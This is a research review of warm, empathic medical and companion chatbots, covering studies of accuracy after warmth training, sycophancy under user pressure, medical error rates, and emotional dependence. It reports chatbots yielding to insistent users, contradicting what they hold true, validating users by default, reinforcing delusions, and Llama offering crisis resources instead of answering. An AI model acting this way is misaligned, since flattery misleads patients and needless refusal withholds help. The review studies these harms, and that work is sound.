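Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the decline comes from the retraining rather than the warmth. They reason that fine-tuning a model on casual conversations of any tone can make it worse at exam questions because the two are so different. To test this, they retrained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table gives the models' scores on two medical tests, MedQA and a test of medical reasoning.

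| Model and test | Before retraining | Retrained on original replies | Retrained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B, MedQA | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 49% | 37% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 47% | 37% | 37% |

Retraining on the original replies caused nearly all of the drop in scores. The warm replies lowered scores further, by an average of a third of a point on MedQA and one point on medical reasoning.

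This conflicts with the cold control, but the two teams tested different things. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, and small models may be easier to damage. In the earlier study, only the smallest model's general knowledge suffered. The earlier team ran its cold control on larger models, but a cold style might improve accuracy enough to hide some harm from retraining. Their comparison shows that those models answer less accurately in a warm style than in a cold one, but not how a warm style compares with an ordinary one. Retraining a large model on the original replies would help to settle this, but neither team did so.

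Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself may worsen medical answers. When they instructed Llama to be warm, without retraining it, its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%, so retraining can't explain the fall. But the instruction evidently changed much more than tone, since it also raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%. The detailed prompt may have helped it work through the problems.

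The researchers also retrained the models on a smaller set of examples closer to the tests. Retraining on warm replies changed MedQA scores by no more than two points, so warmth doesn't necessarily ruin a model's medical knowledge. But it made all three models more likely to contradict, when pressured, what they otherwise said was true. Honesty on this test fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. In the first experiment, by contrast, the warm models were more honest than those retrained on the original replies. The effect of warmth seems to depend on what else is in the training data.

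Emotional questions can also reduce the accuracy of models that have not been made warmer. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical reasoning questions, and accuracy fell in five of the six models tested. The original Llama's score dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis-support resources instead of answering. A version retrained to be warm dropped only from 53% to 49%. A frightened patient may therefore get a worse answer even from an ordinary model.

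### Newer models and insistent users

Commercial models change faster than researchers can repeat these experiments. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, without retraining them. Another language model played a user who kept pressing for a particular answer over five messages. A language model judge scored sycophancy separately from whether the replies acknowledged what the user had shared. Many earlier tests counted any sympathy as sycophancy, which would penalise the kind but firm reply about the swollen calf.

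The models tended to give in under sustained pressure from the user. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, they became less sycophantic but also colder. A model can score well on both sycophancy and warmth, but doing so throughout a conversation is apparently hard for current models. The results probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a test model had failed. One of the six subject areas combined health with finance and law.

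Medical tests suggest that a model's size and the task both matter. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study in which larger models resisted patients' false beliefs better, although models that reason at length sometimes justified them. By contrast, early work described in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that models trained on human feedback became less truthful as they got larger. The review of chatbots' habits mentions a test in which ten models faced increasingly insistent medical objections. How well they resisted depended on the clinical task and on how they responded.

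*The Patient Is Always Right?* describes a way to tell whether a model changes its diagnosis out of sycophancy or because it has learned something new. A simulated patient describes the symptoms once to each of nine models, then repeats a belief about the cause in three more messages. How wrong the belief is varies, and some patients express no belief. If a model changes its diagnosis only for patients who express a belief, the change can't be due to new medical information.

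### How often the advice is wrong

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the most detailed error rates for medical advice. Its latest version includes models tested in May and June 2026. The researchers used 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variations of them. Three physicians judged a long list of possible actions for each case, and the researchers counted an error as severe only if all three agreed that it could cause severe harm.

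Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described trying the drug again with precautions as reasonable.

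More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Studies of overtrust mostly test whether people believe false statements, so they may miss the harm omissions cause. A patient can be right to believe everything in an incomplete answer and still be harmed by what it leaves out.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any of the models. That supports the argument that a chatbot may be better than nobody. But doctors wrote these questions and knew which details to include. The grading was also strict, since advice that a model implied but didn't state often counted as omitted. Wu and colleagues warn that their figures don't measure how often patients would be harmed in practice.

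In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions to be unsafe. That is closer to what an ordinary user would experience.

The newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 have since been tested on NOHARM. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Phull (2026), the chief medical officer of Doximity, says that the competing product his company sells did better than both. He doesn't give error rates for any of the three.

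### People who use chatbots to decide what to do

An accurate model does not necessarily help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

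When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better at deciding what to do than people without a chatbot, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Part of the problem was that people left important information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

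People also failed to use good suggestions. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one afterwards. But only 34% of all the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, so accepting every suggestion would also have been a mistake. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly more than among the chatbots' suggestions, so participants did little to filter out the wrong ones. Their trust was poorly calibrated, with undertrust as well as overtrust.

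Bean and colleagues didn't vary the chatbots' warmth, and nobody in the experiment was actually ill. They collected the data between August and October 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Those would probably do better when given the descriptions directly, but that might not help people who leave out half their symptoms.

The experiment also gives a reason for caution about tests like *FIGS*, in which a language model plays the user. When Bean and colleagues repeated their study with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted how the real people did.

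### How the two effects multiply

The harm described by the empathy trap occurs only when someone accepts a wrong answer, so the risk depends on both how often the chatbot is wrong and how often people accept its wrong answers. The figures below are invented, with one piece of advice per consultation.

| Invented figures | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is wrong | 10% | 15% |
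| Wrong advice that users accept | 25% | 40% |
| Consultations in which users accept wrong advice | 2.5% | 6% |

The last row is the product of the other two. Errors are 1.5 times as common and acceptance is 1.6 times as high, so users receive and accept wrong advice 2.4 times as often. The figure in the last row would have been 3.75% if only the error rate had risen, and 4% if only acceptance had. A study that measured just one of these changes would miss more than half of the increase.

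Warmth may also lead people to accept more good advice. Suppose it raises acceptance of right answers from 75% to 85%, as in the earlier invented example of overtrust. In 1,000 consultations, users of the warm chatbot would accept about 48 more right answers and 35 more wrong ones. Warmth would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. That threshold was six when warmth affected only trust, so even a modest loss of accuracy makes warmth much harder to justify.

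The calculation assumes that people accept a warm chatbot's extra errors as readily as its other errors. Sycophantic errors may be more persuasive because they confirm what the user already thinks. If users accepted 60% of the extra errors and 40% of the rest, they would accept wrong advice in 7% of consultations. Errors caused by clumsy retraining might be easier to spot, which would lower the figure. To find the real numbers, researchers would have to have people ask their own questions of an ordinary model and a warmer version of it, then record the errors and who believed them.

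## Evidence on emotional dependence

A chatbot that always gives correct advice can still leave people worse off if they come to need its comfort and see less of their friends or doctors. Most studies of emotional dependence measure only one part of it, such as how sad people feel when a conversation ends or how often they eat alone. Nearly all of these studies are about general-purpose or companion chatbots rather than medical ones.

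### Assigned use and chosen use

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. They split 981 adults into nine groups, combining three ways of using it (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

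People who heard the engaging voice did not become more dependent than the others, as would be expected if an expressive manner caused dependence. The assigned conditions made little difference, and Diel and colleagues, in their review of mental health harms, say the effects were not significant. Both voices at first looked slightly better than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned to personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, though they tended to be less dependent.

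The time people chose to spend with ChatGPT was a better predictor. In every group, those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and to socialise less. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. People who were already isolated may have had more time to talk to ChatGPT. Every group used the chatbot, so the study can't show how the same people would have fared without it.

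### Warmer and colder versions of one chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's manner much more strongly. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, confided in the user and claimed to have had personal experiences.

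In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned some to emotional and personal topics and others to British politics. People felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations with the warm versions ended. The table shows four other outcomes.

| Outcome, in points out of 100 | Warm versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with politics |
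|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Feeling comfortable confiding in it | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The chatbot's warmth mainly made people feel understood. The topic of conversation affected their reliance on the chatbot three times as much as its warmth did. If the two effects add together, someone who discusses their worries with a cold chatbot will come to rely on it more than someone who discusses politics with a warm one.

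Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern known from addiction research, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. Warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more and like it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discuss emotional topics instead of politics.

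They call this pattern a signal of dependency, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a term. The pattern only shows which way someone's feelings changed, so a person who cares very little about the chatbot could still fit it. At the end of the study, 44% of participants gave up some of their own time to say goodbye, twice the rate among people who had talked to a chatbot only once. But they were about as likely to say goodbye to the cold versions as to the warm ones.

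Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version, and very warm chatbots put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was warmer than unmodified Llama but less warm than the moderately warm version. Making such a model slightly warmer could therefore increase attachment, even if making it much warmer would not.

This trial also suggests that a chatbot's warmth, and not only its constant availability, affects how attached people become. Every version was available on the same schedule, so availability can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions. It may explain some of the attachment that both produced, since sadness at the end of conversations also increased among users of the cold versions. The sessions were short, however, and a person who can talk to a chatbot all night might become attached to a fairly cold one. The warm versions also used jokes and invented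 experiences, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of empathy.

Using a warm chatbot for four weeks neither improved nor worsened people's emotional health or social connections compared with using a cold one. Discussing emotional topics with the chatbot left people's emotional health very slightly worse than discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations.

A chatbot's agreement can change how people feel about their relationships even when its tone stays the same. In the three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic one took the user's side, and the neutral one set out several perspectives.

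Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also more inclined to take personal problems to it. Three weeks of sycophancy made them slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), but they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

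The result complicates the case against empathy. People often feel understood by someone who agrees with them, so some of the attachment that critics attribute to sympathetic language may come from agreement.

### Chatbots compared with other ways to spend the time

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part, and those assigned to AI found their conversations pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

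The researchers assigned people at random, so these differences can't have arisen because lonely people chose to use AI. This is the best evidence so far that AI conversations can replace human company. But the effects may be small. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd.

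It's also unclear what caused the harm. The AI group had to talk about personal matters every day, while the control group had no new task, so a month of dwelling on their problems might have lowered people's mood even without a chatbot. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong rumination and make people less inclined to go out. The trial didn't vary how empathic the AI was, so it provides little evidence on whether a less empathic one would have done less harm.

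In a smaller trial reported in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-year university students to text daily for two weeks with a supportive chatbot called Sam, text with another student, or, as a control, write a brief journal entry. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in their journals, but only those who texted another student became less lonely.

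Afterwards, the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the habit, ahead of those who had used Sam. If empathic language were enough to make people dependent, one would expect the reverse. Similarly, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. In both studies, researchers told people to use a chatbot, and those people may have had little need for one.

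Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a short time. In the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants felt less lonely after talking to one. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* reports that a 15-minute conversation reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. An empathetic and friendly chatbot reduced it more than one that was merely helpful.

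This is consistent with the longer trials, because a person can feel less lonely after each conversation without feeling less lonely by the end of the month, as the students who used Sam did. The relief is a real benefit, but it is also why people return to the chatbot.

### The bond with a therapy chatbot

In psychotherapy, attachment can be part of the treatment. The "therapeutic alliance" is the bond between patient and therapist, together with their agreement on the goals of treatment and how to reach them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) describes this alliance as one of the most reliable predictors of whether patients stay in treatment and improve. A feeling that looks like early dependence in a trial of general-purpose chatbots might therefore help someone in therapy.

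The main evidence comes from Therabot, a chatbot fine-tuned for therapy. In a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues, it reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety compared with a waiting list. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* gives its average alliance score as about 3.6 on a 1-to-5 questionnaire. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that users rated its empathy and understanding about as highly as people rate those of human therapists, and that many experienced it as genuinely caring.

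People formed similar bonds with software long before ChatGPT. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, gave the same questionnaire to 1,205 users of Wysa, a therapy app, with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing the app, users rated it 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond, on average. The average rose over the next three days, but only 226 people answered again, probably the keener ones. The research team also included Wysa employees.

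People can feel a bond with an app within days, so a high score probably doesn't require a language model's fluent sympathy. The scores also don't show that the bond helps anyone get better. Patients who are already improving may rate their chatbot more highly, and neither team compared a more empathic version with a less empathic one. The comparison with a waiting list shows that Therabot as a whole was better than waiting.

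These studies refute the idea that attachment to a chatbot is always harmful. A bond may help one man practise going to parties until he no longer needs the chatbot, but keep another at home talking to it. Both men might rate the bond 4 out of 5 during treatment. Researchers would have to find out how easily each man stopped using the chatbot, and whom he talked to afterwards, to tell the two cases apart.

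### Whether loneliness comes first

Much of the research on dependence doesn't involve trials. Of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 36 were about dependence. Nineteen of those only looked for correlations at a single point in time, and one, the MIT and OpenAI trial, was an experiment. Nine of the 32 conceptual papers on harms in general also mentioned dependence, while two mentioned therapeutic misconception. These counts reflect researchers' concerns and don't measure how often the harms occur.

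The questionnaires are another weakness. Many researchers adapted them from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and none has checked the results against a clinical assessment. One questionnaire classed 76% of 1,000 users as mildly to moderately dependent, a share so high that it probably includes a lot of ordinary use.

Lonely or ill people may simply use chatbots more. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The adolescents seemed to use chatbots partly to escape their problems. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of someone's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

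Other evidence suggests that loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their sense of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

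A year-long study of the companion service Character.AI has similar difficulties. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the service intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later and to confide in it more. Those who used it more at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who saw less of other people had lower well-being.

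Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, with the chatbot replacing human company. But they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so someone might have turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being, and the indirect link, through continued use, was only about 0.03 standard deviations. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI.

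Much of the correlation between chatbot use and loneliness probably exists because lonely people are more likely to use chatbots. That can't explain why assigned conversations made people lonelier in the French trial, or why warmer versions produced greater attachment in Kirk and colleagues' study. A lonely person may start using a chatbot and then see even less of other people. If that happens mostly to people who were already isolated, a trial of the general population will show only a small average effect.

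### Users' own accounts and conversations

To study how people come to depend on general-purpose chatbots, Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who already used one at least weekly for emotional support. Eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview. Most had started with practical tasks, such as drafting emails, and gradually began discussing their feelings. One participant noticed this change only after wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

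Participants described substantial support. They got immediate replies without being judged, and help putting their feelings into words, at little cost. Some also wanted to avoid burdening other people, and one worried that friends get tired of someone who is always complaining. Another participant, who worked remotely and saw few people, called Claude a "pseudo friend".

Vecchione and colleagues think several features of the chatbots kept people coming back. Human-like cues made the exchange feel like a relationship. The chatbots validated users by default, so a person describing a quarrel got sympathy without hearing the other side. They also always replied, and little in the conversation brought it to an end. Unlike a friend, a chatbot can discuss the same problem at any hour, night after night, so some designers propose session limits and reminders.

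Participants knew about many of these risks and often carried on anyway, because other help cost too much or was hard to find, though some set limits or stopped. Interviews are good for uncovering such reasons but much less useful for working out which chatbot feature matters most, since participants experienced all the features at once. Constant availability might have kept them coming back even if the chatbot had been less sympathetic. Everyone in the study had found chatbots useful enough to use every week, so the study would have missed people who tried one for comfort and gave up.

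*From Reliance to Overreliance* examined 114 companion chatbot conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, for harm to the user or the user's relationships. They found at least one of these behaviours in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages, and saw harm in 10.5% of conversations.

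Possible signs of overreliance appeared in 72 conversations and visible harm in 12, which supports treating dependence and harm separately. Neither figure is a rate for companion users in general, because volunteers may withhold their most painful conversations and transcripts don't show what happened offline. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours, which is hardly enough to show that someone can't stop using a chatbot.

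For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), researchers analysed companion users' Reddit posts over time, using statistical matching to make the comparison fairer. Companion use was followed by more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also by more expression of grief and more attention to relationships. In 15 interviews, people said that companions had comforted them and let them rehearse social situations, and some described relying on them too much and withdrawing from others. Matching can't account for everything, though. For example, a bereavement could lead someone both to download a companion app and to write about grief and loneliness.

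### Delayed and displaced care

There is much less evidence on whether chatbots reduce people's use of medical care than on whether they reduce contact with other people. The outcomes these trials report include loneliness, mood, attachment and time with other people, but not missed appointments or late diagnoses. The French trial suggests that AI conversations can replace some dinners with friends, but people visit doctors for other reasons, so this doesn't show that AI conversations replace those visits.

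The evidence from Vecchione and colleagues mostly suggests that chatbots don't draw people away from therapy. Some participants turned to a chatbot after they had stopped seeing a therapist because of the cost. One couldn't afford $200, or even a reduced rate from an online service. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable or worries they were too ashamed to tell anyone. But a chatbot can still delay care if it makes someone comfortable enough to stop looking for a therapist.

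The Gallup survey of people who use AI for health information leaves the same question open, because it doesn't show how many of those who didn't want to pay for a doctor would have done so anyway if they hadn't had a chatbot.

Dependence and overtrust would also delay care in different ways. An overtrusting user stays home after believing a wrong answer, as Scott Winters alleges he did. A dependent user might get correct advice to see a doctor and still go back to the chatbot, because talking about the symptom brings enough relief to get through another day. A trial could test both by giving people with new symptoms either a warmer or a plainer chatbot and recording what it advised and when they saw a clinician.

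### Case reports

In 2023, Belgian newspapers reported the suicide of a man who had spent about six weeks confiding his fears about climate change to a companion chatbot. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations. The family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died after becoming attached to Character.AI characters, has made a similar claim. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal person is dangerous even if this happens rarely.

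News reports and court cases can't show how often chatbot use leads to a death. Newspapers and courts hear about cases because someone died, and nobody collects matching accounts from people who felt the same despair, talked to a chatbot and recovered. Diel and colleagues cite an estimate by OpenAI that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress, including suicidal thoughts or delusions. Among so many people, some would die after talking to a chatbot even if the conversations had no effect or prevented more suicides than they caused.

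A single case usually can't establish the cause either. Despair can make someone talk to a chatbot for hours, and the chatbot can then make the despair worse, so a long record of conversations fits both explanations. Transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote and whether it pointed the person towards help, but not what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

Case reports are more useful for suggesting how harm might occur. A review by Diel and colleagues summarises a proposal by Dohnány and colleagues about chatbots and mental illness. In it, a user voices a false belief, the chatbot agrees and adapts to it, and the user returns with the belief strengthened. This is possible, but six of the review's seven articles on chatbots and psychosis were conceptual. The seventh used simulated users and found that chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, especially when the users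 only hinted at them.

Users' attachment to chatbots is easier to observe than its effects. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. The interviews are good evidence that some people find a companion chatbot very hard to give up, but not that they were worse off while they had it. If clinicians routinely asked about chatbot use, as Shelmerdine and Nour propose in *The BMJ*, they would also hear from attached users who had neither lost their chatbot nor come to harm.

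## Design features proposed to prevent overtrust and dependence

Designers could intervene at several points in the empathy trap, but a feature that addresses one problem may do nothing for the others. A user may come to believe that a chatbot cares, or that it is medically competent. The chatbot may reassure someone who ought to be alarmed, or the user may keep returning to it for comfort.

| Problem | Proposed remedies | Evidence so far |
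|---|---|---|
| Belief that the chatbot cares | Reminders that it is a machine, no claims of feeling, presentation as a tool | A trial of warmer and colder versions, but little on reminders |
| Belief that it is competent | Stated uncertainty, specific limits, compulsory steps | Experiments with mixed results |
| Harmful reassurance | Tone matched to urgency, training against sycophancy | Tests of models, but not of patients' decisions |
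| Dependence | Break prompts, session limits, detection of repeated reassurance-seeking, handover | A trial of two weeks without AI, but apparently none of break prompts |

### Reminders that it is a machine

The simplest remedy is a message telling users that they are talking to a machine, either once at the start or at regular intervals. Policies in New York and California require regular reminders, on the theory that people become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it can't feel. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that research doesn't support this theory. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't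 judge or tease them, and confiding tends to increase closeness. A reminder might therefore strengthen the attachment.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders that a chatbot isn't human will hurt isolated people. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person, so a reminder may make them feel even more alone. In the most extreme case, a suicidal user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. One young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

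There is better evidence that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may fail than that it does harm. Several studies show that people become attached despite knowing they are talking to a machine, whereas the prediction of harm rests on reports of sadness and a few tragic cases, none of which tested a reminder. The researchers who predict harm don't propose abandoning reminders. They want studies of when a chatbot should send them and when it should pause them, and they expect less harm in less emotional conversations. A notice at the start of a chat about antibiotics is unlikely to upset anyone, but the same notice could feel cruel to a widower describing his first night alone. The initial notice is also worth having for honesty's sake, even if it doesn't prevent dependence.

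Labelling a chatbot could make patients less open with it. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), 373 people imagined a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. The script was always the same, but average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a labelled chatbot.

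The comparison with the online doctor best isolates the effect of the label, and that difference was not statistically significant. Many participants also doubted that the online doctor was human, with an average score of 5.12 out of 7 when asked whether they had chatted with a machine. The drawbacks of labelling therefore remain uncertain. The experiment also found no sign that people feel less inhibited with a medical chatbot. This seems to contradict Campos-Castillo, but she was describing people who had chosen to confide in a chatbot, and they may differ from people whom a researcher asks to imagine doing so.

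Disclosing the use of AI can even put people off human doctors. Americans in a randomised survey reported less trust, and less intention to seek help, when a physician's profile mentioned AI-assisted diagnosis. Han and colleagues, who cite the survey, don't think this justifies hiding the use of AI.

### Claims of feeling and the companion role

A chatbot that never claims to have feelings has less need to remind users that it has none. It can say "That sounds frightening", which is about the patient, instead of "I hate to think how scared you are", which claims a feeling the chatbot probably doesn't have. Han and colleagues accept that a system can acknowledge distress without presenting itself as a clinician with feelings. The chatbot can still use the word "I" in statements that are true and useful, such as "I can't examine you".

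In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli and colleagues propose changing the chatbot's role to that of a tool, arguing that people who see it this way have clearer and more limited expectations of it. It could help them keep a journal, monitor symptoms, learn about a condition or deal with paperwork, but it shouldn't become their main relationship. Marketing matters too, since Diel and colleagues report that describing a companion chatbot as "compassionate" or "empathetic" may mislead people about its abilities. *Tool or Companion?* is a conceptual paper and doesn't specify or test an interface.

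The four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to a test. The warm versions moved users' views of the chatbot about 14 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. Users rated them no more helpful than the cold versions (a difference of 0.2 points out of 100). Over the month, the cold versions became more engaging and the warm ones less so. A company could apparently make a chatbot more like a tool without making it seem less useful, although it would lose some of its initial appeal.

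Making the chatbot colder had small emotional drawbacks. Conversations with the warm versions left people feeling 2.5 points better in the moment. Among those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Removing the chatbot's access to earlier conversations made almost no difference to attachment. The trial changed all the warm features together, so the effect of removing only the claims of feeling is unknown.

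People can become attached to a chatbot even if its manner is machine-like. Professionals interviewed for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* thought the therapy app Wysa carried little risk of dependence because its replies felt impersonal. They worried more about Replika, which one of them "could have spent all night on". But these were predictions, and Wysa users report forming a bond with it within days.

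A chatbot's role can also change with use. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), people who happen to get good emotional support from AI during a practical task become more likely to choose AI for support next time and less likely to choose a person. Calling the product a tool on the first day may therefore do little to protect someone whose use of it changes over several months.

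Some users will dislike the change. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote one who found a scripted mental health app "frustratingly dumb" and another who felt they had lost a last chance to talk when a chatbot refused to discuss strong emotions. Others exchange tips online for getting around the restrictions. Users also reported something like grief when Replika removed a companionship feature and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Launching a chatbot as a tool is therefore probably kinder than turning an established companion into one.

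### Uncertainty and specific limits

A chatbot that states its uncertainty can show users which advice to check, but only if it expresses uncertainty more often when it is wrong. Suppose 10 of its 100 answers are wrong and it marks 20 as uncertain. If 8 of the wrong answers are among those 20, a user can find them by checking only the marked answers. If the chatbot marks answers at random, checking the marked 20 will find about 2 errors. If it adds "I could be wrong" to all 100, the warning doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

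Chatbots don't reliably express doubt where it is needed. In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses*, Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini questions that matter to young people with melanoma, a skin cancer. The answers were less reliable on scientifically complex or unsettled subjects, such as genetics and the long-term effects of treatment, and often included no mention of their limitations.

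Readers may also miss a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. According to Yazan and colleagues, the AI that made people worse at medical questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment was part of a test of expressions of uncertainty.

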